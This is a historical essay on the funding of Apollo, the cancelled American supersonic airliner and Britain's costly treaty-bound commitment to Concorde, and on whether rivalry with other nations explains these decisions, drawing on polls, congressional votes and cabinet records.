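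By 1967 the race probably mattered most because it had led Kennedy to publicly promise a landing by a set date. His death made it awkward for his successor to break that promise. NASA could also keep to the date with less money than it had once wanted. In September 1963 its new head of manned spaceflight, George Mueller, found that the first landing might slip to 1971, so he cut the number of test flights. According to NASA's own history, more funding probably would not have produced an earlier landing, because engineers still had to solve basic problems with the lunar module, the craft that took astronauts down to the surface. It was not ready until summer 1969.

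### An unpopular programme

Apollo never needed much public enthusiasm. In May 1961 Gallup asked Americans whether they wanted to spend an estimated $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, and 33% said yes and 58% said no. Support was about twice as high when Gallup left out the cost, according to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society.

The race itself motivated few Americans. In 1964 only 26% agreed that the country should "go all out to beat the Russians in a manned flight to the moon", according to Gallup (1999). A year later, when pollsters asked people to pick the government's top three priorities, 4% chose reaching the Moon before Russia.

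Two surveys by the pollster Louis Harris, in 1965 and July 1967, allow a rough estimate of how much the rivalry added to public support for the space programme. Harris asked people whether the programme was worth $4 billion a year, and whether they would favour continuing at the present rate "if the Russians were not in space". Support was slightly higher on the first question. The comparison is imperfect because only that question mentioned the cost, but if anything the cost should have lowered support. A plurality backed the programme in 1965, but by July 1967 a plurality opposed it, even on the question that did not mention the cost.

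The historian Roger Launius collected these and other polls in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), and argued that the popular memory of a nation united behind Apollo is wrong. Through most of the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. More than half said Apollo had been worth the cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% did. By April 1970, a Harris poll found that 39% thought so and 56% did not. Launius concluded that the government had gone to the Moon for "hard-edged political reasons" connected with the Cold War, while the public generally acquiesced.

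Public acquiescence was enough to keep Apollo funded because opposition was broad but not strong. Launius reports that in summer 1965 a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it. About half wanted neither or had no opinion. People who would rather spend money on water pollution or job training did not necessarily want Congress to stop a programme already under way.

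Congress had its own reasons to keep funding Apollo. In 1962 Webb told Kennedy that NASA's bill had passed without any opposing votes in the Senate committee, the House committee or a roll call of the whole House. By the time members had doubts, the programme was employing people across the country. Schultze recalled little pressure from liberals to move money from space to social programmes, because many of them came from states that were receiving space money. In January 1967 Olin Teague, the Texas congressman who oversaw manned spaceflight in the House, put the number of people working on space programmes at 400,000 and expected it to halve within the year.

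The same Congress that cut Apollo's budget by 2% gave little support to NASA's plans for the 1970s, although they too would have created jobs in members' districts. The moon landing had a deadline, was associated with the late President Kennedy, and already had much of its hardware in production. The later plans had none of these advantages, and the belief that America was winning the space race made them easier to turn down.

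### After the landing

Webb stopped buying parts for further Saturn V Moon rockets on 1 August 1968, almost a year before Apollo 11, which limited NASA to the 15 it had ordered. It still planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20. On 4 January 1970 Thomas Paine, Webb's successor, cancelled Apollo 20 so that its rocket could launch Skylab, an orbiting workshop. NASA cancelled two more missions that September, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago* (2020), and Apollo 17 became the last landing in December 1972.

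Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, called the week of Apollo 11 the greatest since the Creation. By December he was telling associates that he saw no need to go back to the Moon six more times. After an explosion nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in April 1970, he feared losing astronauts, and in 1971 he tried hard to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 until his advisers talked him out of it. This account comes from Logsdon's *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014).

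Nixon also refused to fund NASA's September 1969 proposal to prepare for sending people to Mars in the 1980s. In the days after Apollo 11 returned, when enthusiasm should have been at its height, a Gallup poll had found 53% opposed to setting money aside to land an astronaut on Mars and 39% in favour. In March 1970 Nixon announced that space must become "a normal and regular part of our national life", planned alongside the government's other undertakings. NASA therefore had to compete with them for money on ordinary terms, as Kennedy had told Webb it would have to if there were no race.

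The break-even rule would recommend this. Once the United States had landed first, another landing could prevent little further loss of prestige, so the later missions had to be justified by their science and other benefits. The money already spent did not keep them going either. Two of the 15 Saturn V rockets never flew, although NASA had already paid for most of the work of building them.

Competition with the Soviet Union therefore explains very well why Apollo began, but only partly why it continued. It accounts for the doubling of NASA's budget in 1962 and 1963 better than any other reason Kennedy gave in private. From 1964 the landing depended increasingly on the deadline, on Johnson and on the jobs and contracts already in place. The race did not persuade Congress or Nixon to pay for longer stays on the Moon or a flight to Mars.

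The race mainly sped up the Moon landing. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026). The race also left NASA larger. In fiscal 1973, with the Moon missions over and no Mars programme to replace them, its budget was still about twice its 1961 level after inflation.

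## Why did the United States stop its supersonic airliner while its rivals kept building?

Apollo lost much of its funding once Americans thought they had won the race to the Moon, but Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner while the country was behind. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968 and Concorde on 2 March 1969, before Boeing had begun to build a prototype. Fear of these rivals was not enough to keep the American programme alive. The Senate first voted against it in December 1970, and both houses ended it in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

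### Kennedy's conditions

In June 1963 Kennedy proposed an aircraft that would weigh 350,000 pounds, carry a 35,000-pound payload 4,000 miles, cruise at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound and cost airlines about as much to run as an ordinary jet. In *The Supersonic Transport*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write that few people doubted engineers could build a supersonic airliner, but it was unclear whether airlines could fly one at a profit. Even the manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal economic case. Kennedy's proposal relied on market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program".

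This finding also weakened the warnings about losing a market to Concorde. Primack and von Hippel think officials knew the technology was premature but felt they had to build a faster aircraft than their rival's, as in an arms race.

Kennedy told Congress that the programme faced three dangers: engineers might not solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not pay its way, and its sonic boom might disturb the public too much. His plan included points at which the government could redirect or end the work if any of these happened. None of the three concerned Concorde, so by his own terms a successful rival was not a reason to continue with a bad aircraft.

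Lyndon Johnson made the programme less of a race. Two financiers whom Kennedy had appointed as advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, reported in December 1963 that it made little sense to rush out an aircraft only slightly better than Concorde. They also recommended that the government pay 90% of the development cost instead of 75%. Johnson accepted both points in 1964. He conceded the first sales to Europe in the hope of winning most of the market later with a larger aircraft that flew at nearly three times the speed of sound. Horwitch writes that McNamara, who chaired Johnson's advisory committee on the airliner, told the aviation agency in 1966 to report anything it was doing differently because of Concorde.

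This was a sensible response to a rival that most of the committee thought weak. But a slower programme had to survive more annual votes and gave opponents time to organise.

### How each repair made the aircraft worse

Boeing won the design competition on the last day of 1966 with a wing that pivoted in flight. The wing would spread wide so that the aircraft could take off with less power, then sweep back for supersonic flight. Government evaluators preferred it to Lockheed's fixed wing partly because they expected less noise at take-off and better fuel economy on routes where the aircraft might have to fly subsonically.

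Swing wings had flown only on much smaller aircraft, such as the F-111 fighter-bomber. Each wing of Boeing's airliner would pivot on a single bearing, which had to be completely reliable because the wings held up the whole aircraft. The bearings and the stronger structure around them added so much weight that the airliner could not carry enough passengers. By September 1968 Boeing had all but abandoned the swing wing, and in January 1969 it submitted a fixed-wing design. This history comes from *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), a master's thesis that followed the programme through the congressional record.

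The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Halaby's old agency was now called, could have kept the aircraft small and uneconomical, enlarged it or cancelled it. It chose to enlarge the aircraft to improve its economics, but a bigger and heavier aircraft makes a stronger sonic boom, and the larger design exceeded Kennedy's limits on the boom.

The engines had a similar history. In 1960 NASA had advised designers to consider noise early. But while the designers were trying to save every pound, the FAA chose General Electric's afterburning turbojet over a quieter engine from Pratt & Whitney. Leo Beranek, a sound specialist who supported the aircraft, estimated that making it meaningfully quieter would bring its weight to nearly 800,000 pounds. The extra weight would have been about equal to the entire payload.

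| | Kennedy's aims, 1963 | The design around 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 350,000 lb | 750,000 lb |
| Payload | 35,000 lb | about 50,000 lb |
| Payload as a share of weight | 10% | about 7% |
| Sonic boom when cruising | under 1.5 lb per square foot | 2 lb per square foot |
| Sonic boom when accelerating | under 2 lb per square foot | 3.5 lb per square foot |
| Engine noise | no louder than existing jets | far louder beside the runway |

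The planned airliner's weight more than doubled while its payload rose by less than half. In October 1966, before Boeing won the contract, an unnamed administration official told The New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

### The sonic boom

A supersonic aircraft pushes air aside so abruptly that it creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosion. This boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, not just when it breaks the sound barrier, and is heard across a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by how far the shock raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal predicted that people would accept a boom of 1 pound, with "probable public reaction" at 2 pounds and "significant public reaction" at 2.5, which it compared to thunder at close range.

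The FAA tested this on Oklahoma City in 1964. For five months, military jets flew over the city's 300,000 residents about eight times a day, making booms that averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. Bell counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage. Primack and von Hippel put the government's bill for broken glass and plaster at about $218,000. Bell reports that, as of November 1969, $123,070 had been paid and $128,788 was still in dispute.

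At the end of the test, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but if the poll was representative, about 80,000 people in one city could not accept them. The test was also gentler than regular service would have been, because all the flights took place in daylight and the booms were weaker than those the airliner would have made even while cruising.

Bell reports an estimate, based on damages awarded after such tests, of $400 to $700 for every million times a person was exposed to a boom. At that rate, an airliner passing over five million people would cause $2,000 to $3,500 of damage per flight, and a hundred such flights a day would cost $73 million to $128 million a year. These figures don't account for the airliner's stronger booms or for the annoyance.

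Bad publicity from two low supersonic flights also hurt the programme. In January 1965 an Air Force jet passed over a missile range in New Mexico at 500 feet and broke windows while the programme's director, Gordon Bain, was telling reporters there that many damage claims were spurious. In June 1968 another low pass injured 15 people at a graduation ceremony at the Air Force Academy, where Kennedy had announced the airliner five years earlier. No airliner would have flown supersonically so low, so both incidents were weak evidence of its normal effects.

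The FAA continued to base many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. The Nixon administration promised in 1969 that there would be none over the United States, and the FAA later banned them. This answered the environmental objection but weakened the economic case, because the aircraft would now have to fly part of the time at subsonic speed or serve fewer routes. Senator Hugh Scott, a supporter, later told Bell that the economics deteriorated after the government made such concessions.

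### Noise, ozone and fuel

The airport noise was harder to judge. Boeing expected the aircraft to climb steeply, so people under its path a mile beyond the runway would hear less noise than they did from a Boeing 707. But beside the runway it would register about 124 decibels on a scale adjusted for how annoying people find a sound, compared with 108 for subsonic jets.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the White House on the programme, told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He put the airliner at 125 decibels and each jumbo at 108. Sound energy rises tenfold with every 10 decibels, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times (10^1.7) as much energy. But people hear a 10-decibel rise as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the airliner would sound a little over three times (2^1.7) as loud as one jumbo. FAA and NASA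 specialists complained that Garwin was misleading people. Karl Kryter, who had devised the scale, thought Garwin was technically correct but had chosen an extreme comparison. He added that a 300% to 400% increase in something already intolerable to some people was unacceptable anyway.

The stratosphere became an issue much later. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the new Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that 500 supersonic airliners could raise the amount of water vapour at their cruising height by 50% to 100% over some years. He warned that this could warm the Earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Train was part of the administration, so reporters and senators could no longer dismiss such fears as scare stories.

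Estimates of the harm varied widely. The atmospheric physicist James McDonald told the House in March 1971 that the fleet might cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research accepted that the number was not trivial, but said it meant one person in 20,000. He compared the effect of the ozone loss to that of moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, about a mile higher. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, later calculated that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust could halve the ozone in a year. The New York Times reported his figure in May 1971, two months after the votes that ended the programme.

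The claims about noise and the boom were the best supported, and the government's own advisers had accepted both by 1969. Train was right that the exhaust could threaten ozone, but probably wrong about the main cause. Primack and von Hippel, writing a few years later, reported that nitrogen oxides now looked much more serious than scientists had thought in 1969, and water vapour perhaps less so. They expected the question to remain open until there were better models of the stratosphere. The fear that the fleet's carbon dioxide would warm the planet had less support. Participants in a 1970 study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the fleet would contribute little compared with power stations and cars.

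Fuel use was easier to calculate. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the programme as a White House fellow, told Congress that a 300-seat aircraft would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat per mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. Five hundred of them, each flying the equivalent of three Atlantic round trips a day, would burn 1.2 billion pounds daily, almost as much as all 105 million motor vehicles in the United States. The daily total depends on airlines buying 500 aircraft and using them heavily, but supporters of the programme assumed the same when they promised a profit.

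### Who would pay, and for what

Those promises depended on sales, because the government was to recover its investment through a royalty on each aircraft, breaking even after 300 sales and making $1 billion after 500. Garwin's panel warned that developing the aircraft after the prototype stage might cost another $3 billion to $5 billion, which private investors showed little interest in providing. Kennedy had capped the government's share at $750 million.

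Supporters also argued that stopping would waste the money already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson replied in 1971 that if having thrown away $800 million was a good reason to go on, having thrown away $1,800 million would be an even better one.

In 1970 opponents of the airliner contacted 16 prominent economists, and 15 of them, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against it. The exception, Henry Wallich, was the one who took Concorde seriously. He thought there was a strong case for banning all supersonic airliners, but that the United States should proceed with its own if Concorde proved viable. Even then he saw a case for postponing construction, which might lose some sales but produce a better aircraft at lower cost to the government.

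George Eads, an economist at Princeton, attacked the threat argument by pointing out that it had been made before. After the Second World War, Congress was asked to finance an American jet airliner because Britain was paying for one, the Comet. The Comet entered service more than six years before the Boeing 707, but several broke up in flight, and American manufacturers went on to dominate the market. The comparison was a fair warning against panic, although the 707 had also benefited from Air Force orders for a tanker version.

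By 1970 the government was fighting a war in Vietnam, running deficits and neglecting public transport, and other critics objected to subsidising fast travel for a small minority. Their objection did not depend on the aircraft failing, and members of Congress could share it while still believing that somebody should build the airliner one day.

### The reviews of 1969

Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the American programme soon after he took office. The first was by a committee of senior officials from across the government. Its panel on the balance of payments and international relations concluded that the foreign competition that had prompted the programme was not materialising. The panel thought Concorde's viability was "very much in doubt", mainly because of its noise, limited range and high operating costs.

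This panel also thought an American aircraft would not improve the balance of payments. Manufacturers could sell enough aircraft only if many more people travelled abroad. More of the new passengers would be Americans on foreign airlines than foreigners on American ones, and the Americans would also spend money at their destinations. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, held a similar view in May 1970, but said a viable foreign aircraft in the near future would change his assessment.

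The other panels gave Nixon little reason to continue. They had considerable doubts that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets, expected a very high percentage of people to find the sonic boom intolerable, and thought the benefits to the aerospace industry would be small. James Beggs, the under secretary of transportation who chaired the committee, wrote a more favourable summary. Henry Houthakker, one of the president's economic advisers, complained that the summary distorted the panels' reports.

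Garwin led a group of outside experts in the second review. They recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototypes.

On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the programme would go ahead. "I want the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport," he said, and he presented the question as whether the world would fly in American or foreign supersonic aircraft. Primack and von Hippel judge that all three dangers Kennedy had named had materialised by then.

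Nixon's decision to continue is the best evidence that rivalry kept the programme going. His advisers had recommended stopping after costs rose, so cancellation was a real possibility, and he gave competition as his reason. Whether he feared losing sales to Concorde is less certain. After Congress ended the programme, he appealed to national greatness, saying that a great people must always explore the unknown and "that is why we should have built the SST".

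Nixon's staff wanted to protect the economic argument for the airliner. In July 1970 Nixon asked Walter Hickel, the interior secretary, for his views. Hickel replied that he doubted the airliner would help the balance of payments, and the White House returned his letter with those paragraphs marked for deletion. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had opposed further subsidies in March 1969 but defended them a year later. "I am a soldier," he told a congressman. The administration kept Garwin's report secret until August 1971, after the programme had ended.

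### From a letter-writing campaign to a lost vote

In March 1967 the Massachusetts physicist William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff had become interested in the issue through an article by the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg. Shurcliff ran the league from home on weekday evenings and at weekends, addressing its newsletters with a machine he had built himself. It grew to about 4,000 members.

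His press releases appeared in an average of five newspapers a day in 1967 and 1968. Two newspaper advertisements that cost $7,000 brought in an anonymous gift of $10,000. His *SST and Sonic Boom Handbook* sold more than 100,000 copies, and the league sent other copies to members of Congress. The league also paid for about a third of the campaign against Concorde in Britain.

For some time this had little effect on votes in Congress. Senator William Proxmire tried to remove the airliner's first large appropriation in 1963 and kept trying, but in 1967 he won only 19 votes. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington state, where Boeing was based, boasted, "I could have had half of those if I'd needed them." He and his fellow Washington senator Henry Jackson chaired committees that controlled money and legislation other senators wanted. Even in late 1969, after Representative Henry Reuss had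 forced the release of the official committee's papers, both houses approved the programme by wide margins.

Within a year, Boeing was ready to build prototypes, and the administration asked for $290 million, up from the $85 million that Congress had just provided. The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, brought environmental protests across the country in an election year. Moss helped unite the separate groups in a Coalition Against the SST, which gave members of Congress arguments and publicised the economists' statements. When the Department of Transportation sent each congressman a map of the subcontracts his state could expect, the coalition responded with a map by Eads showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

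The table gives the main votes, counted as for or against the programme whatever the wording of the motion.

| Date | Chamber | For | Against | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | 58 | 31 | Cut $280 million to $80 million |
| October 1967 | Senate | 54 | 19 | Cut $142 million to $1 million |
| December 1969 | Senate | 58 | 22 | Remove all funds |
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 | Procedural vote protecting $290 million |
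| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 | Remove all $290 million |
| 8 December 1970 | House | 213 | 174 | Accept the Senate's removal |
| 16 December 1970 | House | 205 | 185 | Procedural vote protecting a $210 million compromise |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 | Remove all funds |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 | Restore the funds |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 | Revive the programme |

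The vote counts for March 1971 come from American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet*. Bell gives House votes of 217 to 203 for that month and 176 to 162 for May 1970.

After the Senate's vote in December, negotiators from the two houses agreed on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate filibustered the compromise, which put the Department of Transportation's entire budget at risk. The two sides then agreed to fund the airliner at the lower rate until 30 March 1971 and to hold a separate vote before then.

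Supporters now argued for the airliner by pointing to foreign competition. A group of unions and companies bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a picture of the Tu-144, "the best that rubles could buy". The Treasury secretary, John Connally, promised that the programme would add up to $22 billion to foreign trade over 20 years. William Magruder, who ran the programme, warned that the American share of the non-communist market for jet airliners could fall by 15 percentage points if the Europeans succeeded. Opponents replied that this would still leave the United States with 69% of that market.

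They also said the programme would create 150,000 jobs. But when the Senate first voted against it, a Boeing spokesman said 4,800 people were working on the airliner in Seattle. The Harvard economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future. Far fewer members of Congress therefore had workers to protect than with Apollo.

Finally, supporters asked for money to build just two prototypes, which could not harm the atmosphere and might answer the environmental questions. Bell points out that 100 hours of test flights were unlikely to show what a fleet would do over many years. The proposal also undermined the promise of royalties, which depended on the aircraft going into production.

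House rules had changed too. Members had often voted on amendments by walking past tellers who counted them without recording names. The March vote was on the record, so members could no longer support the airliner without their constituents knowing. In May the House voted to continue development with $85 million meant for winding up the contracts, but the Senate refused a week later.

### Why members of Congress changed sides

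To find out, Bell sent questionnaires in February and March 1974 to 395 current and former members of Congress, including all the senators who had taken part in at least two of three selected votes and all the House members who had changed sides. He added a sample of consistent supporters and opponents from the House, balanced by region and party. Few people completed the ten questions, so he sent a three-question version to the remaining senators and House switchers. He received 134 replies, of which 114 were informative enough to use.

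| Position on the airliner | Questionnaires sent | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always for | 163 | 48 |
| Always against | 149 | 41 |
| Changed from for to against | 51 | 19 |
| Changed from against to for | 32 | 6 |

Few people changed sides, and especially few became supporters. Politicians were also explaining their votes three or more years later, when they knew how Concorde had sold, so anyone who had once feared the aircraft had reason to play down that fear. Bell checked the answers against speeches in the Congressional Record where he could, and found them consistent.

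Most who turned against the airliner cited its cost or other priorities. Patrick Caffery of Louisiana called it "too much money for something we didn't need". Len Jordan of Idaho objected that it would far exceed Kennedy's limit of $750 million. George Aiken of Vermont wanted better transport between his state and the rest of the country first, and Robert Packwood of Oregon preferred a fast train between Salem and Portland. Several still liked the aircraft. A smaller group, including Birch Bayh of Indiana and Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania, cited environmental harm, usually along with the expense.

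Concorde appears mainly in the answers and speeches of congressmen who switched to supporting the programme. John Flynt of Georgia did so because of Concorde, despite lingering doubts. Robert Roe of New Jersey and Jim Wright of Texas thought American airlines would have to buy foreign aircraft if there were no American one. John Myers of Indiana turned against the programme and then back in its favour in May 1971, citing Concorde and the balance of payments. Others in this group did not want to waste the money already spent. William Whitehurst of Virginia thought it foolish to stop four-fifths of the way through.

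The threat argument therefore changed some votes, but too few to save the airliner. Bell's mailing list suggests that 19 senators moved from support to opposition and only one moved the other way. In the House, 32 members became opponents and 31 became supporters, so the changes almost cancelled out. New members, higher turnout and the recorded vote probably mattered more there.

Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opponents could have stopped the airliner alone. Even people who voted against it because of its cost often believed that the environmental campaign had been decisive for Congress as a whole. Primack and von Hippel put more weight on money. They think that environmental harm first made the airliner a national issue, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities, and that expert testimony about the poor economics settled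 the matter. They also believe that better-informed public criticism might have ended the programme between 1964 and 1968.

The two accounts fit together if the environmental campaign led Congress to look closely at the programme and the cost then decided many members' votes. The Stanford finding had been available since 1963 and the official panels' reports since late 1969, but neither had moved many votes by itself. The campaign made it politically safer to act on them. Stopping was also fairly cheap, at about $85 million to close the contracts, whereas Britain and France had a treaty that made withdrawal difficult.

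### The market that was not lost

After the vote, Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airliners. The country did give up its supersonic programme, so we can check whether he was right.

Airlines once held options on 74 Concordes, but in 1973 Pan Am, whose order had hurried Kennedy's announcement, and Trans World Airlines dropped theirs. According to American Heritage, airlines did not believe they could sell enough tickets for an aircraft that carried about 100 people and burned more fuel than a 747, which could hold up to 452. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought Concorde, and its makers built 16.

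The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, did worse. One broke up at the Paris Air Show on 3 June 1973, killing the six crew and eight people on the ground. The Tu-144 did not begin carrying passengers until 1 November 1977, more than six years after the American advertisements had announced its arrival, and the Soviet Union withdrew it after a fatal fire less than a year later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

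So the loss that supporters of the American aircraft had warned about was close to zero, and if the government had matched Concorde, it would have paid to enter a market that barely existed. A larger and faster American aircraft might have sold better than Concorde. But Boeing later abandoned another supersonic airliner project, again largely funded by the government, because it could not reach a viable price.

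Europe did eventually become a serious competitor to Boeing, through Airbus's subsonic aircraft. Magruder's forecast of a 15-point loss had included the first of these, the A300. A supersonic airliner would have done little to meet that threat. Karl Ruppenthal, a Stanford transport professor and former airline pilot, had warned the Senate in 1971 that by concentrating on supersonic flight the country might give up the market for comfortable, efficient short-haul aircraft, where he thought the real demand was.

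## Why did Britain and France keep paying for Concorde?

Britain and France had much the same evidence about supersonic travel as the US Congress had in 1971. Concorde was loud at take-off and made a sonic boom. At a 1998 meeting of former ministers, officials and engineers, Nick Gardner, the British official responsible for its cost estimates, recalled that no economic appraisal ever showed any chance of recovering the development cost. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) contains the participants' recollections and cabinet papers from the 1960s. The papers give unusually direct evidence of why British ministers kept paying for an aircraft that many of them wanted to cancel.

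### A treaty with no way out

The threat argument did help launch Concorde. In November 1962 the deputy prime minister, R. A. Butler, warned the cabinet that holding back "while America and perhaps Russia and France go ahead" could mean giving up the large passenger aircraft business. But most of his committee thought the project could not be justified on normal expectations of an economic return, and he added that an American aircraft might oust Concorde anyway. Peter Baldwin, who was in the cabinet secretariat, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone." On that account, Macmillan was concerned about competition from France, Britain's partner in the project.

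The commitment grew while officials were drafting it. In July 1962 they were working on an agreement for further feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November the draft covered designing an aircraft, and the treaty that ministers signed on 29 November covered designing and producing one. Its seven short articles, published by the UK Foreign Office, contained no break clause and no limit on cost. They also did not cover what would happen if one partner wanted to carry on alone, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1974).

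Several people close to the treaty remembered the missing exit clause as deliberate. Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, told his private secretary that you could not start something so big with the French on the assumption that you were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British wanted to stop the French from backing out. Tony Benn, later the minister responsible for Concorde, gave the same explanation in Flight International, writing that Macmillan had little confidence that the French would stay in the project. Aubrey Jones, who first proposed a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, also hoped that the Treasury would find it harder to cancel a project that Britain shared with another country. These are all late recollections, and officials who searched the files found no record of the reason. But they suggest that ministers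 deliberately made withdrawal costly, mainly to keep France in the project, and that this later made it hard for Britain to leave.

### The attempt to leave in 1964

Ten days after taking office in October 1964, the Labour government announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde urgently, though ministers had already decided to cancel it. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, learned of the decision on his third day in the job. He doubted that the aircraft would ever pay, but he thought it foolish to decide to break a binding treaty without first consulting the French. The cabinet overruled him and sent him to Paris to tell them.

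The French indicated that they might sue in the International Court of Justice, and the government's law officers advised that Britain would lose. Denza, who researched the likely damages, explained that Britain would have had to cover France's losses. France would then have had all the credit for the aircraft while Britain paid half the bill. Jenkins remembered a figure of £200 million, but half of the whole development estimate was then less than £140 million, so he may have been thinking of a later review that used the same number. He also feared that whenever the government refused to pay for something, critics would say it could have afforded it if it had not thrown away £200 million by breaking the law. In January 1965 he told the Commons that the government still had doubts but would stand by the treaty.

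It is uncertain whether France would have sued. Jenkins later heard strong hints that the French were about to give way. Handel Davies, an aviation official who spoke to his French counterparts at the time, was sure the French would have gone to court. Another official, M. J. Michell, came to believe that French lawyers had expected to lose. Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, wondered in 1966 whether the French would be glad to stop if they could blame the British. If he was right, the treaty had trapped both governments, because whichever withdrew first would be blamed and might have to compensate the other.

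### Rising costs and repeated reviews

The official estimates below cover development in both countries. The second column, which removes inflation, comes from Hansard (1974).

| Date of estimate | Cash, £ million | 1962 prices, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

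The real cost rose to about three and a half times the first estimate. According to Hansard (1981), the final bill was £1,126 million in cash, of which Britain paid £574 million and France £552 million. That was only £61 million above the 1973 estimate despite the high inflation of the 1970s, so the total in real terms was probably close to £575 million.

Weight caused much of the increase, as it had for Boeing. Gardner said that a heavier Concorde needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a stronger structure to carry it. That added weight, which required even larger wheels. The engineers redesigned the aircraft at least twice, and the contracts may have encouraged this. According to San José State University, contractors' profits fell if an agreed design overran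 its budget but rose again if the design changed. Some of those involved also blamed hasty decisions on the perceived need to stay ahead of the American airliner. If they were right, the race made Concorde more expensive.

Philip Jones, an official who worked on Concorde from 1967 to 1973, said that the cabinet examined the project every three to six months and that ministers "would have got out of it if they could". In June 1966 Trend told Prime Minister Harold Wilson that the economic case for withdrawing was stronger than ever. Britain expected to spend £250 million on development and recover at most £35 million. Trend listed the drawbacks of withdrawing as the risk of leaving supersonic aviation to the Americans, a sharp contraction of the aircraft industry, damages to France and a loss of credit in Europe. He thought withdrawing could cost nearly as much as continuing.

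In January 1968, when it was looking for savings after devaluing the pound, the cabinet came closest to weighing what cancelling would save against the compensation Britain might owe. Cancelling would save about £200 million. But Britain would owe British firms £50 million and might owe France as much as £200 million, so it could end up £50 million worse off. On those figures, cancelling would have saved money on average if the chance of having to pay France the full £200 million was below 75%. The attorney general thought the chance of having to compensate France was high, because Britain had no legal grounds for leaving. Some ministers still wanted to cancel, since the savings would come at once and Britain probably wouldn't have to pay damages for three years. Others objected that this amounted to a forced loan from the French.

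The cabinet instead asked Benn, then minister of technology, to seek French agreement on a minimum number of firm orders. If the orders did not come, Britain could leave the project, arguing that circumstances had changed. In a letter to The Independent, *The real story is that I fought to see Concorde fly*, Benn says he was trying to avert immediate cancellation by agreeing a spending limit with France.

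The cabinet had expected that waiting for a better legal case would mean spending another £100 million by the spring or early summer of 1969, about half of what cancellation would have saved. In March 1969, according to the government history blog's *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), the attorney general put the risk of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty. Benn, a Bristol MP, reminded colleagues that 16,000 people were building Concorde, half of them in the city. Ministers again postponed the decision.

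### The decision of 1974

By early 1974 the legal obstacle had weakened. A joint committee of British and French officials agreed that the market had virtually disappeared and that the aircraft was commercially unviable, the kind of change in circumstances Britain had been waiting for. Conservative ministers were no more hopeful than Labour ones. Michael Heseltine, the aerospace minister, had called the project "hopeless" in 1973, according to the released papers reported in BBC News' *Concorde 'hopeless'* (2005).

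Benn, back in office as industry secretary, published the officials' figures in March. The table gives the net cost to British public funds from April 1974 to April 1978, at January 1974 prices (Hansard, 1974). The ranges depend on how many aircraft were sold. The figures for every option except stopping at once include £90 million to buy British Airways' aircraft.

| Choice | Cost, £ million |
|---|---|
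| Stop production at once | 80 |
| Complete 16 aircraft | 205–245 |
| Complete 19 aircraft | 220–290 |
| Develop a better version and build four a year | 390–490 |
| Develop it and build at the makers' proposed rate | 385–515 |

Stopping was therefore £125 million to £165 million cheaper than completing 16 aircraft. But the £80 million estimate for stopping covered only contracts, redundancy and unemployment pay, and damages to France could have made stopping more expensive than finishing. Ken Binning, who ran the British side of the programme, recalled that officials still thought a French claim for breach of treaty was quite likely to succeed.

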